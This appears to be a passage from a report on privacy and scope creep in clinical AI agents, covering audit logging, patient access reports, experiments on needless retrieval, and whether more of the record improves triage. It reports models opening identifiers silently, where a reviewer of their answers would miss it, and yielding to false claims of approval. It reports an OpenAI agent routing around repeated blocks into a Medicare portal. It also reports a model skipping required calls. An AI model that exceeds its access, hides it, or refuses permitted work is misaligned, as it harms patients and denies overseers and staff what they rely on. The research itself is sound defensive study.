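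The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has a draft on how AI agents should identify themselves and obtain permission. According to *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), a related proposal, the draft's minimum audit fields include the agent, the person or account it acts for, the resource or tool, the action and the decision. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that these fields omit details of the action, such as an email's recipient. The omission would also matter when an agent reads patient data, because a search for one magnesium result and a search for every observation on a patient both count as reading observations, and only the request details distinguish them.

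Who writes the entry also matters. Zhao describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one message, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of granting permission for it. The firm's policy required that permission, so the claim is false, even though the agent's own log appears to support it. Digital signatures wouldn't solve this problem, because they can show that nobody changed an entry but not that the agent logged everything.

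In a hospital, the FHIR server should therefore record each request and the items it returned, and the system that assigns work should fill in the person, task and purpose. An auditor can then compare the server's entries with the agent's log. If the server sent a counselling note that doesn't appear in the agent's log, that log is incomplete. An entry in the agent's log that doesn't match any on the server suggests that the agent got the data from somewhere else.

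Even a complete entry doesn't show whether the agent needed the counselling note. Zhao argues that a claim about an agent can be checked only if it names the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent reads only what it needs" doesn't meet that standard. A claim that does is "In March, the agent that fetches kidney values received only creatinine results", which one counselling note in the server's log would disprove. For triage, somebody would first have to decide what counts as needed.

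### Shared service accounts

Hospitals often connect outside software to the EHR through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If the triage, scheduling and prior authorisation agents all use one account, the log attributes every read to that account. An auditor who finds that the account opened Ms Brandt's letter can't tell whether the triage agent, which needs the letter, or the scheduling agent, which has no reason to see it, was responsible. The hospital also can't withdraw one agent's access without cutting off the other two.

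*AI-Auth* (2026), an earlier version of the Internet draft, requires each agent to have a unique identifier, partly for auditing. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a design for controlling agents' access to tools, distinguishes four identities: the application, the key it used, the user whose identity it uses to read the data, and the person who approved an action. Auditors would then be able to tell the doctor who asked about Ms Brandt's family history apart from the agent that opened her mother's record.

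Separate accounts help only if the agents also keep their credentials separate. Maiti, who reviewed nine agents at a healthcare technology company, found 12 keys to outside services in one agent's start-up file. Another agent's credentials were in a file that any program on the same machine could read. If a second program had used those credentials, its activity would have appeared in a log under that agent's name.

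### What patients can see

Ms Brandt has reason to care about every entry in her access log, and unlike the hospital's auditors, she has only one chart to check. In the United States, however, she has little right to see the log. HIPAA lets patients request an accounting of disclosures, but the accounting omits disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations. It also omits internal uses, so it wouldn't show that a clerk or an agent inside the hospital had read her chart.

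In May 2011, HHS proposed giving patients an access report that would name everyone who had opened their electronic PHI. It never put the proposal into force, and in 2018 it announced that it intended to withdraw it. Such access is feasible, since patients in Estonia can log in to a national health portal and see who has looked at their records. They don't need a solicitor or a prior suspicion, as was needed to start the checks in Nottingham.

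A raw log is hard for patients to interpret because, as Fabbri and LeFevre note, it can be long and full of unfamiliar names, such as that of the radiologist who read an X-ray. They designed their explanations partly so that a patient could click on a name and see why that person had opened the chart. Agents would make the log much longer, since one visit could produce dozens of tool calls. A portal could group the calls by task, with entries such as "The triage assistant, working for your nurse, opened your discharge letter and one counselling note."

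From that line, Ms Brandt could see that the agent had read a counselling note, and she could ask why. She would find it harder to judge whether the agent needed the note, and she might object to the agent reading the discharge letter without realising that this may have saved her life. An entry that names the letter too precisely could also reveal the termination to her partner if he knows her portal password.

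## What clinical AI agents open when the task does not need it

Access logs can't show whether an agent needed what it opened, so most of the evidence on scope creep comes from experiments in which researchers decide beforehand what each task needs. In the most direct of these, the silent-access study, Lee and colleagues ran 374,000 trials to measure how often language models open patients' identifiers for tasks that don't require them, and how often the final answer reveals that they did.

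### How the silent-access experiment worked

Lee and colleagues generated 100 synthetic patients with diagnoses, medications and laboratory results. They replaced each patient's name, date of birth, phone number and other direct identifiers with made-up values called canaries. A canary could reach the model through only one tool, so a canary in the answer proved that the model had used that tool.

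That tool returned ten identifying fields at once, including the patient's name, address, social security number and insurance number. Two other tools returned clinical information and laboratory results without identifiers or dates.

Five of the tasks needed no identifiers: assessing blood sugar control, staging kidney disease, adjusting diabetes medication, estimating cardiovascular risk and checking for drug interactions. The other four needed them because the identifier was the answer, as when a clerk asks for a patient's record number. Without these four, a model that never opened identifiers would have looked perfect.

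The experiment varied the standing instructions that the model received, using four levels:

- an adversarial level, which told the model to gather everything it could with every tool;
- an ordinary assistant's instructions, with nothing about privacy;
- an instruction to leave direct identifiers alone unless they were strictly necessary;
- an institutional policy, based on the minimum-necessary standard, that named the identifier tool as restricted.

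It also varied how the user framed the request. One version was plain, and the other six added a claim of professional authority, a demand for output in FHIR format, a claim of emergency, an instruction to disregard privacy rules, an instruction to fetch the full record first, or an unsupported claim that someone had already approved every tool call.

The five tasks that needed no identifiers appeared with all seven framings, which gives 100 × 5 × 7 × 4 = 14,000 trials. The other four appeared with five framings, adding 100 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 8,000, so a full run had 22,000 trials. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus had five runs each, with the framings reworded each time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had one run each because of the cost. That makes 17 runs, or 374,000 trials.

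In each trial, the model first selected which tools to call, then wrote its answer from the data it had received. It could not call more tools while writing. Software then searched the answer for canaries.

Suppose there are N trials that need no identifiers. In a of them the model calls the identifier tool and a canary appears in the answer. In b of them it calls the tool and no canary appears. The study's three measures are then:

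tool invocation rate = (a + b) / N

silent access rate = b / N

audit gap = b / (a + b)

The audit gap is the silent access rate divided by the tool invocation rate. It is the share of needless access that a reviewer would miss by reading only the answers.

Over the three non-adversarial levels, DeepSeek V4 Pro opened identifiers needlessly in 24.4% of trials (its tool invocation rate), or about 2,560 of 10,500. In 10.4% of trials (its silent access rate), or about 1,090, it did so without leaving a trace in the answer. Its audit gap, the share of needless accesses that were silent, was therefore 10.4 / 24.4 = 43%. In the remaining needless accesses, the model also put identifiers into an answer that didn't need them, which is arguably worse for the patient, but a reviewer could see it.

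### What the five models did

The table covers the tasks that needed no identifiers, at the same three levels. The audit gaps and the pooled figures for GPT-5.5 are calculated from the study's rates.

| Model | Tool invocation rate | Silent access rate | Audit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 43% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 52% |
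| GPT-5.5 | 0.17% | 0.15% | about 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | none to measure |

The first three models opened identifiers needlessly at every level, though much less often under the strictest policy. Their tool invocation rates ranged from 13.8% to 96.9% at the adversarial level and from 1.3% to 6.7% under that policy.

The needless access that remained could be very hard to detect from the agent's answers. Under the strictest policy, Qwen3.6-Plus opened identifiers needlessly in 6.7% of trials. It did so silently in 6.2% of trials, so the audit gap was 93%. A hospital that checked only the answers would have found the problem in about one trial in 200, though it occurred in about one in 15.

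Claude Opus 4.8 made no needless calls in 14,000 trials, even when instructed to gather everything. But when instructed to leave identifiers alone unless strictly necessary, it skipped about 308 of the 2,000 calls (15.4%) that the other four tasks required. A test that counted only needless access would have missed this failure. In a hospital, some of these skipped calls would leave clerks without a record number they had asked for.

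The study's abstract groups GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as making no needless calls, but the detailed results show that GPT-5.5 opened identifiers needlessly in 20.9% of trials at the adversarial level, almost always silently. The rate was 0.51% with no privacy instruction, or about 18 of 3,500 trials, and zero at the two firmer levels.

The comparison between models is rough because Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ran once with a single set of wordings, and the models' reasoning settings differed.

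### Which requests led to excess access

When the user made a plain request, the three models that over-read most opened identifiers in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials over the three non-adversarial levels. The rate rose to between 43% and 76% when the user claimed that someone had already approved every tool call. Lee and colleagues found no silent access when a plain request came with either of the two privacy instructions.

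The 24.4% average depends heavily on the mix of framings, and six of the seven were designed to push the model towards the identifier tool. It shouldn't be read as an estimate of how often an agent would read more than it needed on an ordinary ward.

The framings also affected the models differently. Under the strictest policy, 191 of Qwen3.6-Plus's 216 silent accesses came after the claim of approval, as did 60 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 77. GPT-OSS-120b had none after that claim, but 38 of its 39 came after the instruction to disregard privacy rules. A hospital that tested a model with only one framing could easily miss the one that works on that model.

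Few clinicians would tell an agent to ignore privacy rules, but it is more plausible that someone would falsely claim approval without meaning any harm. For example, a department might get permission to pilot an agent, and someone might write a request template saying the workflow is approved. Staff might then paste the template into every request, including ones the permission didn't cover. The clerk who is curious about Ms Brandt could learn to make the same claim.

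The models' written reasoning suggests that ignorance of the restriction wasn't always the cause. Depending on the model, 8.4% to 29.5% of the traces that led to an identifier call contained an acknowledgment that the data were protected. In one trial under the strictest policy, Qwen3.6-Plus mentioned the restriction in its reasoning but treated the user's instruction as overriding it. These percentages are rough because the two language models that checked the classification agreed on this category only 54% of the time.

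### Whether the identifiers improved the answers

Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored the answers for completeness on a four-point scale without being told which ones had followed an identifier call. For all three models, answers that followed a needless call scored lower on average, by 0.002 to 0.137 points. These differences could be due to chance, but the confidence intervals ruled out an average gain of more than 0.15 points.

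The one exception was DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose answers to requests that claimed approval scored 0.86 points higher if it had opened the identifiers. Part of this difference came from failed answers, because about a quarter of the responses without an identifier call contained only the code for a tool call. When Lee and colleagues excluded these responses, the difference fell to 0.71 points. They did not control when the models opened the identifiers, so the comparison can't show that the identifiers caused the higher scores. A second model also rescored a sample of the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with the original ones.

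A passport number is unlikely to help anyone stage kidney disease. The result removes one possible excuse for opening identifiers, but it doesn't show whether additional clinical history improves an answer, which is a much harder question.

### Limits of the experiment

The experiment's biggest limitation for a hospital is that it separated identifiers cleanly from clinical data. Ms Brandt's discharge letter has her name at the top, and the sentence about her clot also mentions the termination. No tool could return the information about the clot and withhold the termination without editing the text.

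The study also counted only calls to the identifier tool. If an agent had read Ms Brandt's counselling notes while looking for her kidney value, its silent access rate would still have been zero. So the experiment measures only one narrow kind of scope creep, and probably one of the easiest to prevent. The measure is also coarse, because the tool returned all ten fields at once. A model that needed only a date of birth received the social security number too, and the study counted the call as necessary.

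The investigators used clinical guidelines to decide which tasks needed identifiers, and no clinician reviewed their decisions. A doctor might object that it is good practice to confirm a patient's identity before changing a diabetes medication, which would make some of the calls in that task sensible.

Other features of the design could have made the figures too high or too low. At every level, the identifier tool's description marked it as restricted, so even the level without a privacy instruction contained a hint. An agent whose tools have no such description might over-read more. The software searched for exact values and predetermined fragments of them, so it could miss a paraphrased identifier and wrongly count the access as silent.

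The study doesn't show that any model would have broken the law. Lee and colleagues treat the requirement that each call be needed as a stricter rule that a hospital might choose to impose on agents.

The study's results come from models run between 25 May and 15 June 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer ones since. Newer models may resist false claims of approval better, but the study did not test them. Checking each proposed call before it ran nearly eliminated needless access in the one model tested this way.

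### Retrieval of clinical data in FHIR-AgentBench

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring excess reading of the clinical record itself. The team matched 2,931 questions from clinicians to real, de-identified hospital records and listed exactly which items in the FHIR record each answer depends on. Four-fifths of the questions need two items or fewer, while the average patient's record holds about 9,000. A full record is about 3 million tokens in FHIR format, more than the tested models could take in at once, so the agents had to select what to read.

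The benchmark scores that selection with two standard measures:

precision = needed items retrieved / all items retrieved

recall = needed items retrieved / all items needed

An agent with low precision retrieves a lot of information that the question doesn't need, while one with low recall misses information that the question does need. Across four models and five agent designs, average precision ranged from 0.33 to 0.58. The most accurate agent answered 50% of the questions correctly, with a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.68.

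Those averages overstate the agents' precision because about a quarter of the questions have no answer in the record, and the benchmark's breakdown gives these a precision of 1. On questions about observations, the largest group, the best agent's precision was 0.024, meaning that on average it needed about one in 41 of the items it retrieved.

Most of this apparent over-reading resulted from the search tool rather than the agent's choices. In four of the five designs, the tool returned every item of a given type for the patient. To count a patient's haemoglobin tests since a certain month, one agent retrieved all 176 of the patient's observations to find two. The tool gave it no way to request fewer. Lee, Bach and colleagues attribute the low precision to this design, which favours retrieving every relevant item over excluding irrelevant ones.

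In the fifth design, the model wrote its own FHIR queries and could filter by code and date. Precision rose to between 0.46 and 0.58, but recall fell to between 0.40 and 0.44, partly because some queries were too narrow. One agent searched for a patient's breathing rate under a standard code that the hospital's data didn't use, and found nothing. A narrower search protects privacy only if the agent knows how the hospital labels its data. Otherwise, the agent misses the information it needs and may have to search again more broadly.

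Low precision can also mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. One agent was asked how many times a patient's stoma output had been recorded. It searched the procedures, retrieved 98 of them and answered zero. The correct answer was 68, and all 68 entries were observations, so the agent needed none of the procedures it retrieved.

The cause makes little difference to Ms Brandt, because the excess data reach the model either way. But the hospital needs to know the cause to fix the problem, since replacing the model won't help if the tool can't return less data.

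The benchmark also offers some evidence that narrower retrieval helps accuracy. When the agent had found everything it needed to answer a question, it was correct more often if it had retrieved less additional material. This is only a correlation, and questions that produce bulky results may be harder. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and all worked within a limit of 32,000 tokens, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

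### How written guidance changes the choice of source

*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested which source agents choose when they could find a fact without opening a confidential account. Each of its 55 invented tasks lacks one fact, which the agent can get by asking the user, reading a public page or opening a confidential account. All three give the same value, so opening the account is never necessary. For example, to book a ride from an airport, the agent needs to know the arrival terminal. A public flight-tracking page lists it, and so does the traveller's private account, which also contains passport details.

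Biéchy and colleagues tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and counted 3,300 valid runs per model in each main condition. The table shows the average share of those runs in which the agent opened the confidential source.

| Condition | Runs that opened the confidential source |
|---|---|
| No privacy guidance | 30% |
| No guidance, request framed as urgent | 30% |
| No guidance, user unavailable | 45% |
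| Privacy instruction | 28.9% |
| Labels rating each source's intrusiveness | 22.7% |
| Instruction and labels | 14.9% |
| Instruction and misleading labels | 33.8% |

Instructing agents to prefer the least intrusive source that was good enough barely changed the average rate on its own. Labels alone lowered it somewhat more, and the two together halved it. One explanation is that agents need the labels to identify intrusive sources and the instruction to give them a reason to avoid those sources. The experiment can't show whether this is what happened inside the models.

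It might also help explain why written rules worked better in the silent-access study. The identifier tool's description in that study already marked it as restricted, so adding a policy combined an instruction with a label. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The misleading labels marked the confidential source as the least intrusive option and asking the user as the most intrusive. With these labels, agents opened the confidential source more often than with no guidance at all. The effect varied by model. GPT-OSS-120b's rate rose from 8.3% with the instruction alone to 17.7%, while the rate for Google's Gemma 4 model didn't change. This is a concern for hospitals such as the one in Essen, where document labels were often missing or wrong. If someone filed Ms Brandt's letter under a harmless category, the label might make some agents more likely to open it.

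The condition with the user unavailable is closest to Ms Brandt's arrival at 3 a.m. Without guidance, GPT-OSS-120b had the lowest rate of the five models, at 10%, largely because it asked the user in 58% of runs. When nobody could answer, its rate rose to 42%. Biéchy and colleagues estimate that in more than half of the runs where it would have asked the user, it went to the confidential source instead, although the public page was still available. A hospital that tests an agent during the day, with staff ready to answer its questions, may therefore underestimate what the agent opens at night.

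Health is only one of the 11 categories of personal information in PrivacySkills, which isn't a clinical test, and it has just five tasks. Mistral's model opened the confidential source in about 52% of the health runs, but five tasks are too few to conclude much from that. The choices are also simpler than in a hospital, where a public page rarely has the answer. To learn about Ms Brandt's clot, a triage agent would have to ask her, ask someone who knows her history, or open the record.

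### Two incidents outside the laboratory

In two real incidents, AI agents obtained health-related information that nobody had meant them to have. Neither was a clinical agent reading an EHR.

The first is the transcription agent that joined the Ontario physicians' meeting in 2024. Its permission resembled a clinical agent's, in that a recurring invitation kept letting it in, much as an outdated role keeps a chart open to someone who no longer needs it. But the agent transcribed whatever the doctors discussed, rather than searching a record or choosing what to retrieve. It also revealed its access by emailing out a summary. If it had only stored the transcript, the hospital might never have found out.

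The second incident involved an OpenAI agent and Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that OpenAI's research team had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. After repeated blocks, the model tried other routes and gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal, where it opened public and non-public files. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said the access occurred during internal training and evaluation.

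The portal publishes statistics, not patient charts. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the data as aggregated medical statistics and said the agent had accessed no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). In its notification to the Australian government, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI said the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records or personal information.

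A clinical agent that reads too much usually has valid permission to open the record, whereas this agent exploited a security flaw. It also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age. In both cases, the agent pursued an ordinary task further than anyone had authorised.

The access also went unnoticed for a long time. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, the team emailed the agency that runs the portal, which didn't see the email until the next day, 84 days after the breach.

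The tools in the silent-access experiment answered every request, so the experiment couldn't show what a model does after a refusal. The Australian agent responded to refusals by looking for another way in. If a hospital's server refuses to release Ms Brandt's letter, an agent that behaved like this might search for the same fact in a referral, an insurance claim or her mother's chart. The hospital would have to restrict every route to the information and log failed attempts as well as successful ones.

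## Whether more of the record makes triage more accurate

The main argument for giving a triage agent the whole record is that the agent will triage more accurately. Blocking every route to Ms Brandt's discharge letter makes sense only if the agent can do its job about as well without the letter. Unneeded identifiers brought no clear benefit in the silent-access experiment, but it is harder to rule out a benefit from old diagnoses, medicines and letters.

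### The claim and the minimum set

A hospital could use the same rule for every patient to select which part of the record the agent reads, such as "today's complaint, the vital signs and the medication list". The claim that more of the record makes triage more accurate means that the share of patients the agent assigns to the right triage level keeps rising as that part grows towards the full record. The share could also level off early, or fall.

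Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, offer a way to define how much is enough. They study the prompts that people type into chatbots, and look for the version of a prompt that reveals least while the answer stays good enough:

maximise Priv(τ(x; a)) subject to Util ≥ γ

Here x is the original prompt, and a is a list of choices to keep, blur or delete each personal detail. τ(x; a) is the prompt after those choices, Priv measures how private it is, Util measures the quality of the answer, and γ is the lowest acceptable quality. The formulation puts utility first, because privacy only decides between versions that already meet the floor. For a patient record, the floor can sit a chosen margin ε below the accuracy of the full record:

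minimum set = the least revealing S for which A(S) ≥ A(R) − ε

The hospital still has to choose ε, and a margin of one percentage point means accepting up to 10 more wrong triage levels per 1,000 patients. Somebody also has to rank how revealing each part of a record is. Zhou and colleagues asked at least five people to compare pairs of prompts for privacy, and the consensus score was below 0.8 in over half of the cases. Patients might disagree just as much about whether a termination or a course of counselling is more private.

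Accuracy is also hard to measure, because most triage studies count a level as right if it matches the one staff recorded at the time, and staff make mistakes. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which 32.2% met the definition of mistriage, though only 3.3% were under-triaged, meaning they were given too low an urgency. The recorded level also reflects what the nurse had read. If Ms Brandt's nurse never saw the letter and recorded level 3, an agent that read it and proposed level 2 would count as wrong. These studies can therefore miss the value of history that staff didn't use.

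### Studies in which more data helped

The largest gain from patient history comes from an older study of a slightly different outcome, hospital admission. *Predicting hospital admission at emergency department triage using machine learning* (Hong, Haimovich and Taylor, 2018) used data from 560,486 visits to three US emergency departments. The study trained statistical models, not language models, to predict admission at triage. One set of models used triage information such as the complaint, vital signs and the nurse's ESI level. Another used history, including past diagnoses, medicines, laboratory results and earlier visits. A third used both, and all three included demographic details.

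The table shows results for one of their algorithms. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen discharged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column applies when the model wrongly flags 15% of the patients who go home.

| Data | AUC | Admitted patients the model caught |
|---|---|---|
| Triage information only | 0.87 | 69% |
| History only | 0.87 | 73% |
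| Both | 0.92 | 83% |
| A small selection from both | 0.91 | 79% |

About 16,600 of the 56,000 visits in the test set would have ended in admission, so the rise from 69% to 83% means the model identified roughly 2,300 more of them, a substantial gain. But admission isn't the same as urgency. A patient can need a bed without needing to be seen first, and 45% of level 2 patients in the same data went home.

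The small selection is the more interesting result for privacy because it delivers 10 of the 14 percentage points without past diagnoses, laboratory values or old vital signs. It contains the ESI level, demographics, counts of earlier visits, admissions and procedures, and the number of medicines of each type. It also includes religion and marital status. Hong and colleagues chose the variables by how much each improved the prediction and gave no weight to privacy, so a selection without those two might do just as well.

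There is less evidence on how accurately language models assign triage levels. Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, gave 2,000 real emergency cases to four systems built on Claude models, first with only the symptoms and basic patient information, then with the initial vital signs as well. They counted exact matches with the recorded ESI level and also used a looser measure that accepts a level one step too urgent, so level 1 patients must still get level 1. The table shows the change in percentage points after adding vital signs.

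| System | Exact match | Looser measure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a search of medical abstracts | +1.65 | −1.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +2.20 | −0.40 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +3.30 | +0.15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +1.30 | −5.65 |

When given vital signs, three of the four systems made more exact matches but also more of the worse errors, in which the level was not urgent enough or at least two steps too urgent. For Claude 3 Haiku, the fall of 5.65 points amounts to 113 of the 2,000 patients. Whether the extra data improved accuracy depends on whether a hospital cares more about exact matches or about avoiding the worse errors.

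Gaber and colleagues also tested an aid that required no more of the patient's data. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no vital signs but could search 30 million abstracts of medical research, its exact matches rose by 1.90 points, almost as much as with the vital signs, but its score on the looser measure fell by 4.60 points.

The choice of model can matter more than either addition. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The models received age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness where staff had recorded them, but no earlier history. The study measured agreement with the doctors' ESI levels by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises an error by the square of its size, so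 missing by three levels counts nine times as much as missing by one. DeepSeek v3.1 reached 0.467, while GPT-5 in its instant mode reached 0.176 on the same kind of information. These models are no longer current, but a hospital disappointed with its triage agent should probably try another model before giving the agent access to more of the record.

Zhu and colleagues come closest to measuring A(S) as S grows. They generated 4,041 nurse-patient conversations from real emergency records and tracked each fact from the moment the simulated patient disclosed it. After every round, a simple statistical model predicted the ESI level from the facts disclosed so far. By the tenth round, the model was right 59% of the time, compared with 42% for always guessing the most common level. Its uncertainty fell from 1.61 nats, the value when all five levels are equally likely, to about 1.04.

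However, obtaining more facts did not always reduce uncertainty, because it also mattered which facts they were. Zhu and colleagues had 11 language models play the nurse. After ten rounds, GPT-5.6 had obtained 66.1% of the available facts and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B had obtained 60.3%, yet the predictions based on their conversations were about equally uncertain.

### Which of these data a privacy rule would withhold

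A study supports broad access to the record only if the data it added are data that a privacy rule might otherwise keep back.

| Study | What it added | Would a privacy rule withhold it at triage? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaber and colleagues | Temperature, pulse, breathing rate, oxygen and blood pressure | No, staff measure these for triage |
| Zhu and colleagues | Symptoms, medicines and history that the patient reports | No, the patient decides what to tell |
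| Hong and colleagues | Past diagnoses, medicines, results and hospital use | Possibly, for some of it |

Any sensible rule would let a triage agent see vital signs such as a pulse of 118. The conversations in *ELICITED* show that history is informative, but also that an agent can get much of it by asking. They covered 86% of the facts that the study had marked as important for triage, without the nurse reading those answers in the chart. Of the three studies, only Hong and colleagues' tested the kind of data in dispute, and its models predicted admission rather than triage level.

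### When later evidence doesn't change the answer

Additional data help only if the model uses them. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do so, using 425 generated triage conversations and 50 that clinicians wrote. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, first received only the opening four turns, in which the patient states the main complaint. They then received the rest in four steps and proposed an ESI level each time.

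The models' agreement with the correct level hardly improved after the opening turns, and for some models it got worse. Srirag and colleagues altered the conversations to find out why. Deleting later turns made almost no difference, but deleting the first four changed the first score by 0.02 to 0.21, and the change persisted at every later step. When the researchers moved those four turns to the end, the final score returned to normal. The models apparently settled on a level based on the complaint and stayed near it.

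The models could pick out warning signs from the later turns and even work out the main complaint from them, so they had not simply overlooked the later evidence. But in the four open-weight models, the average surprisal of the correct triage level rose by 0.74 to 1.82 nats as the conversation went on, which means the typical probability they gave to the right answer fell by a factor of between two and six as they received more information. Asking the models to reason at length or to plan first did not remove the plateau.

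Three clinicians read 50 of the generated conversations and could choose when to commit to a triage level. Unlike the models, they tended to wait for the later turns, and they reached agreement scores of 0.887 to 0.943. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295 on the same conversations under the same rules.

This is strong evidence that more information doesn't automatically improve a model's triage. It is weaker evidence against reading the record, because the same six models scored between 0.592 and 0.701 when they received the complaint, symptoms, vital signs and other fields together as one completed record. The models seem to have trouble when evidence arrives bit by bit during a conversation. An agent that hears "short of breath", settles on level 3 and only then opens Ms Brandt's letter might have the same trouble, and so read about her termination without changing her place in the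 queue.

### Obstetric decisions from a whole record

*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole record more directly, although on obstetric decisions rather than triage. Its 1,500 multiple-choice questions come from the records of 976 pregnancies at one hospital. Each question asks for a decision at a particular point in a pregnancy, and a textbook or guideline rule determines the right answer. Three junior doctors checked 100 of the questions, and a majority judged the answer correct in 96.

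Seventeen models answered every question from three different inputs. One contained only the evidence relevant to the decision, the second contained all records from the same day, and the third contained the full history up to that point, which averaged 30,800 tokens. Gemini-3-Flash scored as follows:

| Input | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Relevant evidence only | 79.1% |
| Full history | 68.7% |
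| Same-day records | 67.1% |

Every model did worse with the full history than with the relevant evidence alone, by between 7.6 and 22.7 points. Fourteen of the 17 models did better with the full history than with the same-day records, but the average gain across all 17 was only about 2 points. Gemini-3-Flash gained 1.6 points, less than the 2.4-point margin of error on each of its scores. On these questions, selecting the relevant evidence improved scores much more than providing the full history.

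A hospital couldn't reach the 79.1% score by hiding pages, though. Xiang and colleagues assembled the relevant evidence when they already knew the rule and the answer, so their selection showed which facts matter, which is part of what the model would otherwise have to work out. If someone gave a triage agent only Ms Brandt's complaint, her pulse and the sentence about her clot, the choice of that sentence would be a strong hint.

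Accuracy also fell as the records got longer, and emergency patients' records can be much longer. The median Wisconsin patient arrived with about 98,000 tokens of notes, three times the average in the obstetric study. But accuracy doesn't always fall much with length. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) gave models the complete records of 183 patients in breast cancer screening or care. The best model answered 95.3% of 1,664 questions correctly. Its accuracy fell from 96.4% on the shortest quarter of the records to 93.8% on the longest, which ran to 26,739 tokens.

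The difference may arise because the Finnish questions asked for facts, such as whether a patient had drug treatment before surgery, and so specified what to look for. Deciding when to deliver a baby requires the model to identify which facts are relevant. Triage is more like the delivery decision. Xiang and colleagues also tested fast commercial models and fairly small open-weight ones, so the strongest current models may lose less accuracy when given a full history.

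### Six ways to read the same history

Xiang and colleagues next kept the full history available and varied only how the model read it. The figures are averages over three Qwen3.5 models.

| Method | Accuracy | Change from reading in full | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full history | 59.6% | | 30,951 |
| Read it as page images | 52.7% | −6.9 | 11,433 |
| Retrieve once | 58.9% | −0.7 | 4,308 |
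| Retrieve once, favouring recent records | 59.2% | −0.4 | 4,089 |
| Summarise week by week | 57.9% | −1.7 | 61,968 |
| Search actively | 64.2% | +4.6 | 35,786 |

In one-step retrieval, software splits the history by date, compares the meaning of each piece with that of the question, and passes the ten closest pieces to the model. The model processed about 14% as many tokens as it would have with the full history and scored 0.7 points lower. The margin of error is 1.4 points, so there may be no real loss. If a hospital accepted a margin ε of two or three points, this method would stay within it on these questions while withholding most of the text from the model.

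In active search, the model first works out what the question is about, then writes its own searches and reads the results, for up to 20 rounds. This was the most accurate method and the one that works most like a clinical AI agent. Its gain of 4.6 points is well outside the margin of error. The gain was largest, at 5.7 points, on decisions that depend on earlier visits. But active search processed 16% more tokens than reading the full history, so it doesn't obviously reduce the amount of text used.

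However, token counts are a poor measure of privacy. The page images took about a third of the tokens but showed the model the entire history. An active search may process the same passage again in each round, so 35,786 tokens could come from a much smaller part of the record. For one-step retrieval, the token count understates how much of the record is processed, because the software has to compare every piece of the history with the question. To judge these methods against the minimum-necessary standard, a hospital would need to count the distinct documents each one opened and identify which systems received them.

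Favouring recent records made little difference overall. On decisions that depend on earlier visits, retrieval that favoured recent records scored 54.5%, against 56.8% for plain one-step retrieval. That gap is small and could be due to chance, but it fits the concern about limits such as Duke's two-year window. Limiting access by recency is attractive for privacy because it requires only each record's date, but it can hide the older history that such decisions need.

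### Why the smallest sufficient set appears only afterwards

A hospital can't simply give the agent the relevant evidence, because identifying that evidence usually requires knowing the correct answer. Xiang and colleagues began with a clinical rule, matched a patient to it, and fixed the correct answer before collecting the evidence that supports it. A triage nurse starts with the patient and has to work out the answer.

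The search that Zhou and colleagues designed has the same limitation. It works in four steps:

1. Delete or blur one personal detail at a time. If the answer fails both ways, keep that detail.
2. Delete as many of the remaining details as possible, blurring those that can't go entirely.
3. Check whether the answer is still good enough.
4. If it isn't, restore a little information, starting with the least private change, and check again.

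The check compares the model's answer with the known correct one for exam questions, and with the model's answer to the complete prompt for open-ended requests. So the search can find the minimum only if someone already knows the answer or has already shared everything. Trying every selection is also impractical, because the median patient at the hospital in Essen has 52 documents, which makes 2<sup>52</sup> (about 4.5 quadrillion) possible selections.

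As a shortcut, Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to predict what information they would need. Most of the predictions disclosed more than the search had found necessary, and on medical exam questions almost all of them did. The models tended to make a detail vaguer when they could have deleted it.

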